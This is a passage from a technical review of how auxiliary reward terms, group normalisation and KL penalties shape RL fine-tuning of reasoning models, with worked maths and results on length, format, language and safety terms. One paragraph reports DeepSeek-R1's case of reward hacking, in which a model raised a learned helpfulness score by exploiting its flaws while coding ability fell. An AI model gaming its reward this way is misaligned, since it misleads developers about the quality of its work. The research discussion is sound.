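| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.5% | 0.014 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.43 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.33 | 0.7% | 0.021 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 100% | 3.06 |

When four answers are correct, a correct answer has an advantage of about +1 and a wrong one about −1, and length changes these values by less than 1%. When all eight are correct, r is the same for every answer and drops out of the formula. This leaves λ(u − μ_u) divided by λσ_u, so λ cancels, and a coefficient of 0.000001 would give the same advantages. The shortest answer gets +1.53 and the longest −1.53, which is as strong a signal as correctness gives when four answers are correct.

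Software usually adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. When λσ_u is well below that constant, the cancellation no longer holds and the term has little influence.

The same thing happens when all eight answers are wrong. The model then learns to give shorter wrong answers, which may make it less likely to find the solution later.

### Saturation of the primary reward

Unanimous groups are common. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G answers is all correct or all wrong with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For G = 8, this is 0.8% at p = 0.5 and 92% at p = 0.99. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems for which the success rates of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model are known. It finds that 44% of prompts would give no signal from correctness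 with groups of eight, and 17% would still give none with groups of 64.

Bay and Yearick call these groups silent because their analysis has only one reward. If training also includes a length term, the groups are not silent, since answers nearly always differ in length. On a dataset like Big-Math, a length term with λ = 0.001 would be the only signal on 44% of prompts and negligible on the rest.

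That share grows as the model improves. In a simulated GRPO run with 6,000 prompts, Bay and Yearick found that the fraction of unanimous groups rose towards one as the simulated policy mastered the prompts. An auxiliary term that hardly matters early in a run can therefore dominate later, even if the coefficient stays the same.

If pressure for brevity begins to cause mistakes, some groups will contain a wrong answer and correctness will dominate in those groups again, which is a partial safeguard. But at 99% accuracy, only 8% of groups of eight contain a wrong answer, so accuracy can fall somewhat before the two pressures balance. When every answer in a group is wrong, nothing opposes the auxiliary term until the model happens to write a correct one.

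Results from Li and colleagues fit this account. They compared ordinary GRPO with a version that penalised correct answers for being longer than the group's average. After 800 steps with a coefficient of 0.01, accuracy on MATH500, a set of relatively easy problems, was 76.0%, compared with 87.2% without the penalty, and the average answer had shrunk from 5,788 tokens to 1,349. On the much harder AIME 2024 problems, accuracy was 41.4% with the penalty and 41.0% without it. Raising the coefficient twentyfold, to 0.2, barely changed the length of MATH500 answers (1,265 tokens), as one would expect if λ mostly cancels on easy prompts. But accuracy fell further, to 60.5%, so the coefficient still had some effect. The comparison does not isolate normalisation as the cause, and Li and colleagues attribute the losses to a bias towards shallow reasoning on easier problems.

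DAPO, a variant of GRPO, removes the unanimous groups by sampling extra prompts and discarding those where accuracy within the group is 0% or 100%. This keeps an auxiliary term from acting alone if the filter uses r. A filter that uses the total reward would keep these groups, because the auxiliary term makes the totals within each group differ.

How often r varies can matter more than how strongly normalisation scales it. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) analyses training runs in which easy prompts produced a usable update on an average of 5.26 steps per run, compared with 2.14 steps for prompts the model failed to learn. When a group produced an update, the factor 1/σ was only 17% larger for the unlearned prompts.

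### Dropping the division

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed the simplest remedy, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which subtracts the average but does not divide by the standard deviation. The coefficient then sets the size of the signal again. In the example with eight correct answers, the advantages run from −0.0035 to +0.0035, about 140 times smaller than the ±0.5 that correctness gives in an evenly divided group.

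The researchers removed the division by the standard deviation for a different reason. With a single correctness reward, it gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or almost never answers correctly. They also removed a second division, by the number of tokens in each answer. Under that division, each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens is penalised a tenth as much as each token in a wrong answer of 100 tokens, so training discourages long mistakes less than short ones. Among correct answers, it favours short ones. The algorithm therefore influenced answer length even though the reward had no length term, and no coefficient controlled that influence. The researchers found the same flaw in all five open-source implementations they examined of PPO, a related method.

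In experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics problems, answers under GRPO kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter on five benchmarks. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with Dr. GRPO reached 43.3% on AIME 2024 after 27 hours on eight A100 processors. These experiments had no auxiliary reward term, so they do not test whether Dr. GRPO keeps the influence of a small term small. They also changed both divisions at once, so they do not separate the effects of the two changes.

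Studies that changed only the division by the standard deviation found different effects on the primary objective. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), removing the division raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a number puzzle from 0.60 to 0.85, but lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 0.86 to 0.84. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared four variants of GRPO on school mathematics and found average accuracies between 0.497 and 0.537, with differences of up to 0.018 between two runs of the same variant. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) found no clear difference in accuracy.

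The case for removing the division is stronger when the size of a reward carries information. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* concerns models that should answer or abstain according to a stated confidence target. If a group contains only two different rewards, normalisation removes the effect of the gap between them, so the target no longer affects the advantages. Models trained with normalisation did not learn to distinguish the targets, even when the group size doubled from 8 to 16.

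Normalisation can also change the policy that training ends at. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) calculates this end point for a reward with a diversity bonus at λ = 1. Dividing by the standard deviation changed the probability of the best answer by up to 0.19. Policies trained from a 9-billion-parameter model ended within 0.01 of the predictions for groups of four and eight.

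### Normalising each reward separately

Without the division, λσ_u still depends on the units of u. It becomes 100 times larger if a developer measures length in tokens instead of hundreds of tokens. NVIDIA's *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes normalising each reward by its own standard deviation within the group before applying the coefficients and adding the results. The method then rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts. With this method, changing the units of u has no effect.

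The GDPO paper gives an example with two answers per group and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. In one group the answers' total rewards are 0 and 1, and in another they are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in both groups, so satisfying both rewards counts no more than satisfying one. GDPO gives ±0.71 in the first group and ±1.41 in the second.

In the example with eight answers, GDPO gives the length term with λ = 0.001 an effective weight of 0.1% when four answers are correct. When all eight are correct, the length term contributes advantages of at most 0.0015 before the final rescaling. The rescaling enlarges them only slightly if correctness varies on many other prompts in the batch. If the model consistently answers every prompt in the batch correctly, the rescaling makes the length term full-sized again, so GDPO weakens the saturation effect but doesn't remove it.

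Separate normalisation also weights exceptions heavily. A formula in *Cord* (2026) gives a normalised advantage of about 3.0 to the one answer in a group of eight whose score differs from the rest, compared with 1.1 for each answer in an even split. A format score that nearly every answer satisfies can therefore still have a large effect on the occasional answer that fails.

The NVIDIA researchers first tested tool calling, where a model chooses a software function and fills in its inputs. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3, and the format reward was 0 or 1. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model five times with each method, for 100 steps each time.

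| Method | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without the division, the model learned to call tools almost as well but never used the right format. This may be partly because the correctness reward could vary by six points and the format reward by only one. That would explain slow learning, but not why correct formatting fell from 4.7% to zero. Liu, Dong and colleagues suggest that removing the division made training unstable.

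One mathematics experiment gave equal weight to rewards for correct answers and for answers of at most 4,000 tokens. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 29.8% of AIME problems and exceeded the limit in 91.5% of its answers. After training with GRPO, it solved 23.1% and exceeded the limit in 10.8%. After training with GDPO on the same weights, it solved 29.4% and exceeded the limit in 6.5%.

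The advantage was smaller in coding. With a 7-billion-parameter model and a length reward that only fully correct programs could earn, GDPO's pass rates on four benchmarks were 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's. With a third reward for code that ran without errors, the two methods had similar pass rates, but GDPO produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong answers.

Even with GDPO, the coefficient was a poor guide to behaviour. In the mathematics task, when the researchers reduced the weight of the length reward for a 7-billion-parameter model from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5, the share of AIME answers over the 4,000-token limit changed by at most 1.3 percentage points with either method. It rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25. The researchers attribute this to the difference in difficulty between the two goals, since staying under the limit is much easier to learn than solving competition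 problems. In a smaller model, both methods reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while correctness temporarily fell.

### How long a rare behaviour takes to grow

The effective weight determines the strength of the training incentive, but the same incentive changes the frequency of a rare behaviour much more slowly than that of a common one. To see why, suppose a policy has two options. It produces a behaviour that earns u = 1 with probability p, and otherwise gives an answer that earns u = 0, with r the same for both. Training adjusts the log-odds z = ln(p/(1 − p)).

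1. The auxiliary term contributes λp to the average reward. Raising z slightly raises p by p(1 − p) times as much, so the gradient of λp is λp(1 − p).
2. An update with learning rate η therefore raises z by ηλp(1 − p).
3. Converting this back into a change in p multiplies it by p(1 − p) again, so each update raises p by about ηλp²(1 − p)².

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive the same squared factor for correct and incorrect answers. When a behaviour is rare, each update raises its probability p by an amount proportional to p². One factor of p arises because the model seldom produces the behaviour for training to reinforce, and the other because a given change in z changes p less when p is small. Adding up these increases gives about 1/(ηλp) updates for a behaviour that starts at probability p to become common.

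In the earlier example, a behaviour started in 2% of answers, and the best policy at λ = 0.005 and β = 0.001 showed it in 75%. With η = 1 and no KL penalty, the behaviour takes about 11,000 updates to reach 50%, and the first 5,300 only raise it from 2% to 4%. A run that stops after 2,000 updates ends at 2.5%. The KL penalty would slow the rise slightly further. A behaviour that starts in one in a million answers would take 200 million updates to reach 50%.

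On prompts where r does not vary, group normalisation divides the reward by λ√(p(1 − p)), so λ cancels and each update raises p by η[p(1 − p)]^1.5. At the same learning rate, raising p from 2% to 50% then takes about 14 updates with very large groups and about 24 with groups of eight. If the behaviour is so rare that few groups contain an example of it, the number of updates is again proportional to 1/p but still does not depend on λ.

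The update counts are specific to this example, which has one prompt and one adjustable number. A language model shares its weights across prompts, so learning a behaviour on one prompt can speed up learning it on others. The dependence on p is more general. Because of it, a short run can show almost no shift from a term that would cause a large shift in a longer run.

Rad and colleagues also find that training without a KL penalty changes the proportions of equally correct kinds of answer. In their model, the kind that was most common at the start eventually replaces the others. The primary-only policy may therefore lose a rare style that the best policy under a KL penalty would keep.

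### Steady drift and sampling noise

Random variation between batches can also mask the effect of a small auxiliary term. Suppose correctness is unrelated to whether an answer contains a table. In one batch, the answers with tables may still happen to be correct more often, and training will then make tables more common. In another batch, the reverse happens. These random effects partly cancel, and their total after N sampled answers is typically proportional to √N. A consistent bonus for tables pushes in the same direction every time, so its total effect is proportional to N.

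Suppose half of the answers contain a table, half are correct, and tables earn a bonus of 0.01. Each answer adds its advantage to z, multiplied by +0.5 if it has a table and −0.5 if it doesn't. Correctness contributes +0.25 or −0.25 at random, while the bonus contributes 0.0025 on average.

| Sampled answers (N) | Total push from the bonus | Typical size of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
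| 10,000 | 25 | 25 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,500 | 250 |

The bonus overtakes the noise at 10,000 answers. In general this happens at about

N = (σ_r / λσ_u)²

so the same two standard deviations that determine the effective weight also determine how long a run must be for the term to show. If only 2% of answers contained a table, N would be about 128,000. Modern runs can exceed this easily. The NVIDIA mathematics experiments used 500 steps, a batch size of 512 and 16 answers per prompt, which comes to about 4 million answers if the batch size counts prompts.

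This calculation assumes that the samples are independent, that p stays roughly constant, and that the behaviour does not affect r. If tables make answers slightly worse, r produces a steady drift in the other direction, and more samples strengthen both drifts. The policy then shifts toward tables only if the auxiliary term's drift is larger.

Random errors in the auxiliary score slow the drift but do not reverse it, as long as the score is better than chance. Rad and colleagues measure how much better than chance a checker is with J, the rate at which it passes good answers minus the rate at which it passes bad ones. A format checker that passes 90% of well-formatted answers and 40% of badly formatted ones has J = 0.5. Under plain policy gradient, it acts on average like a perfect checker with half the coefficient. When Rad and colleagues added artificial errors to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter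 model learning to program, its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

### What limits movement without a KL penalty

Liu, Chen and colleagues explain why many developers now train reasoning models without a KL penalty. The penalty keeps a policy close to the kind of text on which a learned reward model is accurate, but a program that checks answers is not limited to that kind of text. Removing the penalty also saves the memory and computation needed for the reference model. The argument about accuracy applies to r, but not to a safety or style score from a learned model.

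Without the penalty, the number of updates and the learning rate are the most direct limits on how far a policy can move. Clipping, which both PPO and GRPO use, is another limit. Once an update has changed a token's probability by more than a set proportion relative to the policy that generated the answer, clipping removes the incentive to move it further in that direction.

Clipping at a typical setting of 20% limits how fast the policy changes more than how far, because the allowance resets with each batch. The probability of a behaviour that depends on one token could rise from 2% to 50% in 18 batches, since 0.02 × 1.2¹⁸ is just over 0.5. The rise to 50% could take 72 batches if the probability started at one in a million. Clipping has no effect if the algorithm makes only one update per batch, because the policy hasn't moved when the algorithm computes that update.

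On-policy sampling, in which the model learns from its own current answers, also limits how far the policy moves, and not only by leaving out behaviours that never appear in the samples. Lambert describes work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which many policies could solve a new task, and reinforcement learning tended to find ones close to the starting model in KL divergence. Across their experiments, this divergence predicted how much of its earlier abilities the model forgot, with an R² of 0.96.

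This tendency offers limited protection against an auxiliary term. The evidence comes from comparing reinforcement learning with training on fixed example answers, and does not put an upper limit on the divergence.

### How the KL penalty is implemented

Even when β is above zero, its real strength depends on the code. Training software estimates the KL divergence from sampled answers, and Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, show that formulas which estimate it well can regularise badly. They compare three, using the ratio π/π_ref for each sampled answer:

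- k1 = ln(π/π_ref)
- k2 = ½[ln(π/π_ref)]²
- k3 = π_ref/π − 1 + ln(π/π_ref)

Subtracting βk1 from the reward, as PPO implementations usually do, gives the correct gradient. So does adding βk2 to the loss, provided the model learns from its own current samples. Adding βk1 to the loss only adds noise, because differentiating k1 removes the reference policy and leaves a gradient that averages zero. In an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and β = 0.5, training with this version was almost indistinguishable from training with no penalty.

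GRPO adds k3 to the loss. For an answer that has become more common, the correct force pulling it back is proportional to ln(π/π_ref), which grows without limit as π/π_ref rises. With k3, the force is proportional to 1 − π_ref/π, which never exceeds 1. If an answer's probability has risen from 2% to 75%, the correct value is 3.6, but k3 gives 0.97. For an answer that has become much rarer, the k3 force is too strong. At a hundredth of the reference probability, its value is −99, compared with −4.6 for the correct force.

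These forces lead to different end points for the same coefficients. The following are the shares at which the auxiliary term and the penalty balance for a behaviour that starts at 2%, when r is the same for all answers.

| λ/β | Correct KL gradient | k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 14% |
| 3 | 29% | 68% |
| 5 | 75% | 80% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 90% |

The k3 penalty is much weaker than the correct one at moderate ratios and stronger at very high ones, where answers without the behaviour have become rare. The calculation treats each answer as a single choice, but GRPO applies k3 to every token, so the exact shares will differ in practice. In training runs, Liu, Liu and colleagues found that k3 restrained the policy but left it further from the reference than k2 did.

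The effective ratio also depends on whether the software subtracts the penalty before or after group normalisation. If it subtracts the penalty first, normalisation rescales both terms and leaves λ/β unchanged. In GRPO, the penalty is separate, so normalisation rescales λu but not β. In a group with four correct answers out of eight, the standard deviation is about 0.5, and dividing by it roughly doubles the effective ratio. When every answer is correct, the effective ratio becomes 1/(βσ_u), regardless of λ. For a behaviour in 2% of answers with β = 0.001, that is about 7,000, compared with a nominal ratio of 5 in the earlier example.

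## Measured trade-offs for length, format, language and safety terms

The coefficient λ does not reliably predict an auxiliary term's influence in a real run, so developers have to measure it. They can train several models that differ only in λ and plot each model's primary score against its auxiliary score. The resulting trade-off curve starts at λ = 0, with the primary-only policy π_0, and each further point shows how much auxiliary score a model gained and how much primary score it lost compared with π_0.

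For the best policies under a KL penalty, raising the auxiliary reward u by one more point lowers the primary objective by λ points, where λ is the weight on u. The trade-off curve is therefore flat at first and gets steeper as λ grows. Measured curves differ from this ideal because trained models fall short of the best policy by varying amounts. The ideal curve also includes the KL penalty in the primary objective, whereas published results usually give only benchmark accuracy, which can rise or fall as soon as λ is above zero.

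### Agreement, independence and conflict

Two scores agree when answers that do well on one tend to do well on the other. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, found signs of this for brevity and correctness. They took two small reasoning models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that had been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written answers, and trained them further on mathematics with a reward for correctness alone. On MATH500, the smaller model's answers shrank from 5,310 tokens to 3,469, while its accuracy went from 84.7% to 85.3%. A length penalty would also have favored shorter answers. Arora and Zanette suggest that the answers shrank because the starting models had never been through reinforcement learning, or because the training problems were too easy.

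On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the same training had the opposite effect on the smaller model. Its average answer grew from 676 to 1,283 tokens, and its accuracy rose from 76.3% to 85.8%. A length penalty would have discouraged the longer answers that came with this higher accuracy. So a term can agree with r on one kind of prompt and conflict with it on another, even in the same model.

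Format and correctness were nearly independent in NVIDIA's tool-calling experiment. The choice of normalisation changed the rate of correct formatting by up to 81 points but accuracy by less than 4. The experiment did not vary the coefficient on the format reward, so it is only indirect evidence about that reward's effect.

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* describes a model that DeepSeek trained against a learned helpfulness score. The score rose over several hundred steps while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. DeepSeek gives this as an example of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the reward model. Coding performance may therefore have fallen because the model exploited flaws in the score, not because coding conflicts with helpfulness.

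### One length penalty at several strengths

Arora and Zanette also trained both models with a length penalty at four strengths. A wrong answer earned 0, and a correct one earned

1 − λ·S((length − mean)/standard deviation)

The mean and standard deviation are calculated over the correct answers to the same problem. S is the logistic function, S(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.4, a correct answer one standard deviation shorter than average gets a reward of 0.89, and one that much longer than average gets 0.71. Training took 100 steps on 3,200 problems, with eight answers to each.

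The 7-billion-parameter model gave these results, with the average number of tokens followed by accuracy:

| λ | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,626; 92.6% | 4,044; 93.3% | 13,173; 55.7% |
| 0 | 1,346; 93.6% | 3,340; 92.7% | 11,725; 53.7% |
| 0.05 | 943; 92.7% | 3,259; 92.3% | 10,768; 56.0% |
| 0.1 | 813; 91.7% | 2,824; 92.1% | 10,893; 51.3% |
| 0.2 | 249; 88.9% | 1,978; 88.3% | 9,209; 53.3% |
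| 0.4 | 106; 82.3% | 1,719; 83.3% | 9,832; 51.3% |

Arora and Zanette report that training with λ = 0.1 shortened MATH500 answers by 30% from the starting model and lowered accuracy by about 1 point. Training on correctness alone (λ = 0) produced more than half of that shortening. The auxiliary term's own effect is the difference from that run, with answers 15% shorter and accuracy 0.6 points lower.

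The choice of baseline matters even more for the smaller model on GSM8K. With λ = 0.1, the penalty cut average length by 46%, from 1,283 tokens in the primary-only run to 688, which is almost the same as the 676 before training. It also lowered accuracy by 2.6 points relative to the primary-only run, although the model was still 6.9 points more accurate than before training.

On the training problems, the strongest penalty halved answer length while accuracy stayed at its starting level. Accuracy improved under weaker penalties. A developer who checked only that the model had not got worse would have missed that the strongest penalty prevented this improvement.

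Arora and Zanette prove that the best policy loses no accuracy for any λ below 1. The proof assumes that the model can assign any probability to any answer, so it could write a short correct answer every time. A real model commits to a short or long line of reasoning before the result is certain, and longer reasoning may make a correct answer more likely.

Suppose a model solves a problem 90% of the time when its reasoning is one standard deviation longer than average. Reasoning one standard deviation shorter than average earns more expected reward if it succeeds at least 88% of the time at λ = 0.05, 81% at λ = 0.2, or 71% at λ = 0.4. Under the strongest penalty, the model can increase its expected reward on such a problem while giving up to 19 percentage points of accuracy.

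The penalty also compares each answer with the model's current average length. As answers get shorter, the average falls, and a length that used to count as short becomes ordinary. The penalty keeps pushing toward shorter answers as long as correct answers differ in length, so a longer run at the same λ might have shortened answers further.

Arora and Zanette left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. When they restored it, length and accuracy both fell sharply, as one would expect if normalisation had largely cancelled λ. They also mention that a report on the reasoning model Kimi k1.5 describes a similar length penalty, but apparently without a coefficient that can be adjusted to produce a family of models.

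### Where shorter answers begin to cost accuracy

For the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH500, shortening answers from 3,340 to 2,824 tokens lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, which is within the sampling error for a test with three answers to each of 500 problems. Cutting another 845 tokens lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, and cutting 259 more lowered it by a further 5.0. The loss per hundred tokens cut therefore rose from about 0.1 points to about 2. On the easier GSM8K problems, shortening answers by 40% lowered accuracy by 1.9 points, and shortening them by 82% lowered it by 4.7.

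The smaller model lost accuracy at a lower λ. On MATH500 at λ = 0.05, its answers were 19% shorter than the primary-only run's, and its accuracy was 2.6 points lower. Accuracy then changed little up to λ = 0.2, where answers were 32% shorter, and dropped to 73.0% at λ = 0.4.

Accuracy on AIME did not clearly fall, but this is weak evidence that shorter answers preserve accuracy on hard problems. The test has 30 problems with ten answers each, so sampling alone could give each accuracy figure a standard error of nearly 3 points. No trained version of the larger model averaged fewer than 9,200 tokens. Since the penalty applied only to correct answers, it probably exerted less pressure on hard problems, where a group of eight answers may contain few correct ones.

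Two other methods Arora and Zanette tried produced much shorter AIME answers but greatly reduced accuracy. Cutting off the untrained 7-billion-parameter model at 8,000 tokens gave an average of 6,737 tokens and an accuracy of 41.0%. Training it to imitate its own shortest correct answers gave 5,604 tokens and 20.0%.

In *L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025), the prompt gives the number of tokens the model should use. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.0003 for each token by which the answer misses the target. A 1,000-token miss lowers the reward by 0.3. Targets ranged from 100 to 4,000 tokens, so a correct answer could miss by more than 3,333 tokens, in which case it would score less than a wrong answer of exactly the right length.

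They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way for 700 steps. Because the user can change the target length, this one model has a curve of accuracy against length. Accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of length, so each doubling of length added about the same number of points. Shortening the reasoning lowered accuracy everywhere on this curve, though each token mattered less in longer answers.

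The length term itself seems to have reduced accuracy only slightly. The model scored about 1% below a version trained without length targets, mostly because of lower scores on AIME. Both versions started from a model trained with a 24,000-token limit but were themselves trained with a 4,000-token limit, so the comparison doesn't measure any accuracy lost to the shorter limit.

Aggarwal and Welleck then trained the model for another 120 steps with a reward that treated the target as a maximum. This version matched the one without length targets. It also did better than the exact-target model at similar lengths, scoring 46.2% with an average of 720 tokens across four mathematics tests, compared with 41.2% with 758. The extra training may account for part of the difference, but a maximum also lets the model use fewer tokens on easy problems, whereas an exact target makes it use the full length.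 The form of a length term can therefore matter as well as its coefficient.

The shift in length carried over only partly to other subjects. The average length error was about 3% on mathematics but 20% to 40% on general reasoning and knowledge questions. Further training with the exact-length reward cut the error on general reasoning from 21% to 11%. Behaviour that the reward did not score also changed. Words associated with checking and self-correction appeared about twice as often in 4,096-token answers as in 512-token ones, so shortening a model's reasoning may also remove some of its checks.

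Researchers disagree about how much of the accuracy loss is inherent in a length penalty. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) argues that a fixed penalty makes a model stop reasoning before its accuracy has levelled off. With a penalty of λ per token, reward is highest at the length where one more token would raise the chance of a correct answer by exactly λ. Accuracy is still rising at that point, so some loss is unavoidable at any λ above zero.

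NVIDIA's *DLER* (2025) instead attributes the loss of accuracy to poor optimisation. Its penalty truncates answers at a token limit, and its training recipe adds normalisation across the whole batch, looser clipping and dynamic sampling of prompts. *DLER* reports cutting output by more than 70% while exceeding the accuracy of all previous baselines. Measuring the loss on the primary objective would require a comparison with the same recipe without the limit, because better optimisation could also raise the accuracy of π_0.

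Other results suggest that both explanations are partly right. Arora and Zanette found that λ = 0.4 shortened answers very quickly, and they think the model had no time to adapt. In Li and colleagues' 2026 experiment, the larger of two coefficients barely shortened MATH500 answers further but lowered accuracy by another 15 points, so how training reached that length must have mattered. But even Aggarwal and Welleck's model, after hundreds of steps of practice at every length, was less accurate with a smaller budget.

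*Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) found a range in which a mild length penalty did little harm. It first trained several models with a reward that weighted accuracy at 0.9 and format at 0.1, so a badly formatted correct answer was worth nine times as much as a well-formatted wrong one. It then compared further training with and without a length penalty of 0.1. On MATH500, the penalty gave shorter answers at about the same accuracy, although reinforcement learning without the penalty had already shortened them.

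### A language term that prevents a shift

DeepSeek tested its language score on a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family that Arora and Zanette used. It trained the model with and without the score for about 5,000 steps and tracked language consistency and performance in mathematics and coding. Consistency declined gradually without the score and stayed stable with it. *DeepSeek-R1* describes mathematics performance as comparable in the two runs and coding performance as slightly worse with the score.

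In this case the primary reward alone shifted the model's language, and the auxiliary term prevented most of that shift. Comparing the trained model with its starting point would show little change in language and might suggest that the term had no effect, but comparing it with the primary-only run shows that the term did have one.

*DeepSeek-R1* plots the loss in coding accuracy from its language-consistency reward but doesn't give final figures. The accuracy axis runs from about 38% to 50% and covers the full runs with and without the reward, so the gap between them cannot be much more than 12 points. The paper calls the loss "slight", which suggests that the gap is far smaller. Language consistency stayed between 0.86 and 1 on the plot even without the reward, so the reward prevented a drift of up to about 14 points.

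These results compare only two settings, with the auxiliary reward on and off, so they do not show how the loss in performance depends on λ. They also come from one run per setting, so the slight difference in coding could be due to chance.

### Safety, helpfulness and small changes in the reward

Safety is harder to place on a trade-off curve because developers do not always add the safety score to the other rewards. DeepSeek and Xu, for example, both gave each class of prompt its own reward model. Xu did this in perturbation experiments on a 72-billion-parameter model that handles images and text, with safety, human values and general requests as the classes.

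This arrangement doesn't combine the rewards for any answer into a weighted sum, so the share of prompts in each class acts as a coefficient. Raising the share of safety prompts from a quarter to a half roughly doubles the number of training examples that push the policy's shared weights towards a higher safety score.

Xu trained two models on the same data in the same proportions, changing only the safety reward model slightly between them. The two models performed very differently on a range of safety and human-value benchmarks that differed from the training data, even though the human-value reward model was the same for both.

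A third model used the same reward models as the first, but its training data lacked about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. The safest answer to such prompts may differ from the most helpful one. The third model's results also differed considerably from the first model's.

Xu takes both comparisons as strong evidence that small changes in reward can cause large changes in policy. But Xu reports the results only in a chart and does not state how much the modified safety model's scores differed from the original ones, so readers cannot judge whether the change in behaviour was out of proportion to the change in reward. Xu also trained only one model per condition, so it is unclear how much two runs with identical rewards would have differed.

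Even if the effect is real, ties between equally good answers may not be the cause. The runs used group normalisation, which enlarges small differences between nearly equal scores, and a slight modification is most likely to change those differences. The runs also used a weak KL penalty (k3 with β = 0.001). Training a fourth model with the modified safety scores but without group normalisation would help separate these explanations. Xu acknowledges that the theory lacks systematic empirical validation.

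Xu also discusses experiments by Liang and colleagues on mixing training data from several domains. Leaving out one dataset, such as the science questions in ScienceQA, caused large and uneven changes on other tests. Xu treats this as only suggestive, because leaving out a whole dataset is a major intervention that may greatly change the effective reward.

None of these comparisons varied the safety weight while measuring helpfulness, so they do not show how much helpfulness a policy loses for a given gain in safety.

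### Testing the predictions for small coefficients

Measuring a trade-off curve precisely requires several values of λ, a primary-only run of equal length, and repeated runs to show how much the results vary by chance. None of these experiments is known to have all three. Arora and Zanette used four coefficients and a primary-only run but report no repeated runs. NVIDIA trained five tool-calling models with each method but did not vary the weights in that experiment. Li and colleagues compared two coefficients against no penalty. Aggarwal and Welleck used one coefficient and did not tune it extensively.

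Without repeated runs, it is hard to separate the effect of the length penalty from noise. On AIME, the smaller model from Arora and Zanette averaged 9,399 tokens at λ = 0.05 and 11,570 at λ = 0.1. A stronger penalty is unlikely to have made answers longer, so the difference of more than 2,000 tokens is probably noise.

For small λ, theory predicts that the behaviour shifts in proportion to λ and the loss on the primary objective grows in proportion to λ². The sweep by Arora and Zanette is best suited to testing this. The table shows the changes from the primary-only run at λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.4. If the predictions held at these strengths, the reduction in length would be 4 times as large at λ = 0.4 as at λ = 0.1, and the loss would be 16 times as large.

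| Model and test | Tokens saved, λ = 0.1 and 0.4 | Ratio | Accuracy lost, λ = 0.1 and 0.4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 595 and 1,132 | 1.9 | 2.6 and 16.9 points | 6.5 |
| 1.5B, MATH500 | 777 and 1,754 | 2.3 | 3.4 and 12.3 points | 3.6 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 533 and 1,240 | 2.3 | 1.9 and 11.3 points | 5.9 |
| 7B, MATH500 | 517 and 1,621 | 3.1 | 0.6 and 9.4 points | 16 |

The accuracy loss grew faster than the reduction in length, as the theory suggests, but only one ratio is close to 16. That ratio depends on a loss of 0.6 points, which sampling error could easily have halved or doubled.

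These figures do not refute the theory either, because the small-λ formula applies only when λ/β is well below 1. Arora and Zanette used β = 0.001, so λ/β ran from 50 to 400. At those ratios, the best policy would put most of its probability on the shortest correct answers it could produce. The gradual response in the table therefore reflects how far each model had moved after 100 steps rather than a gradual change in the best policy.

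With β this small, the predicted quadratic loss would be too small to detect anyway. For a score with a range of 1, the predicted loss is at most λ²/(8β). At λ = β = 0.001, that is 0.000125 points of reward, or about a hundredth of a percentage point if the reward is accuracy.

Accuracy is also the wrong quantity for testing the quadratic law, which describes r minus the KL penalty. Under the covariance formula, the average of r alone should change in proportion to λ, rising if the two scores are positively correlated under π_0 and falling if they are negatively correlated. A linear change in accuracy at small λ, or even a small improvement, would therefore be consistent with the theory.

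Accuracy could also fall with the square of the length penalty for a reason unrelated to the KL penalty. Suppose accuracy peaks at 90% with 4,000 tokens and falls with the square of the distance from that length, reaching 80% at 2,000 tokens. By the argument in *Not All Tokens Matter*, a penalty of 0.00001 per token shortens the answers that maximize reward by 200 tokens and lowers accuracy by 0.1 points. A penalty five times as large shortens them by 1,000 tokens and lowers accuracy by 2.5 points, 25 times as much. The loss is quadratic only if accuracy levels off near its peak. If each doubling of length keeps adding the same number of points, as Aggarwal and Welleck found, the length that maximizes reward is inversely proportional to the penalty, and each doubling of the penalty lowers accuracy by the same number of points.

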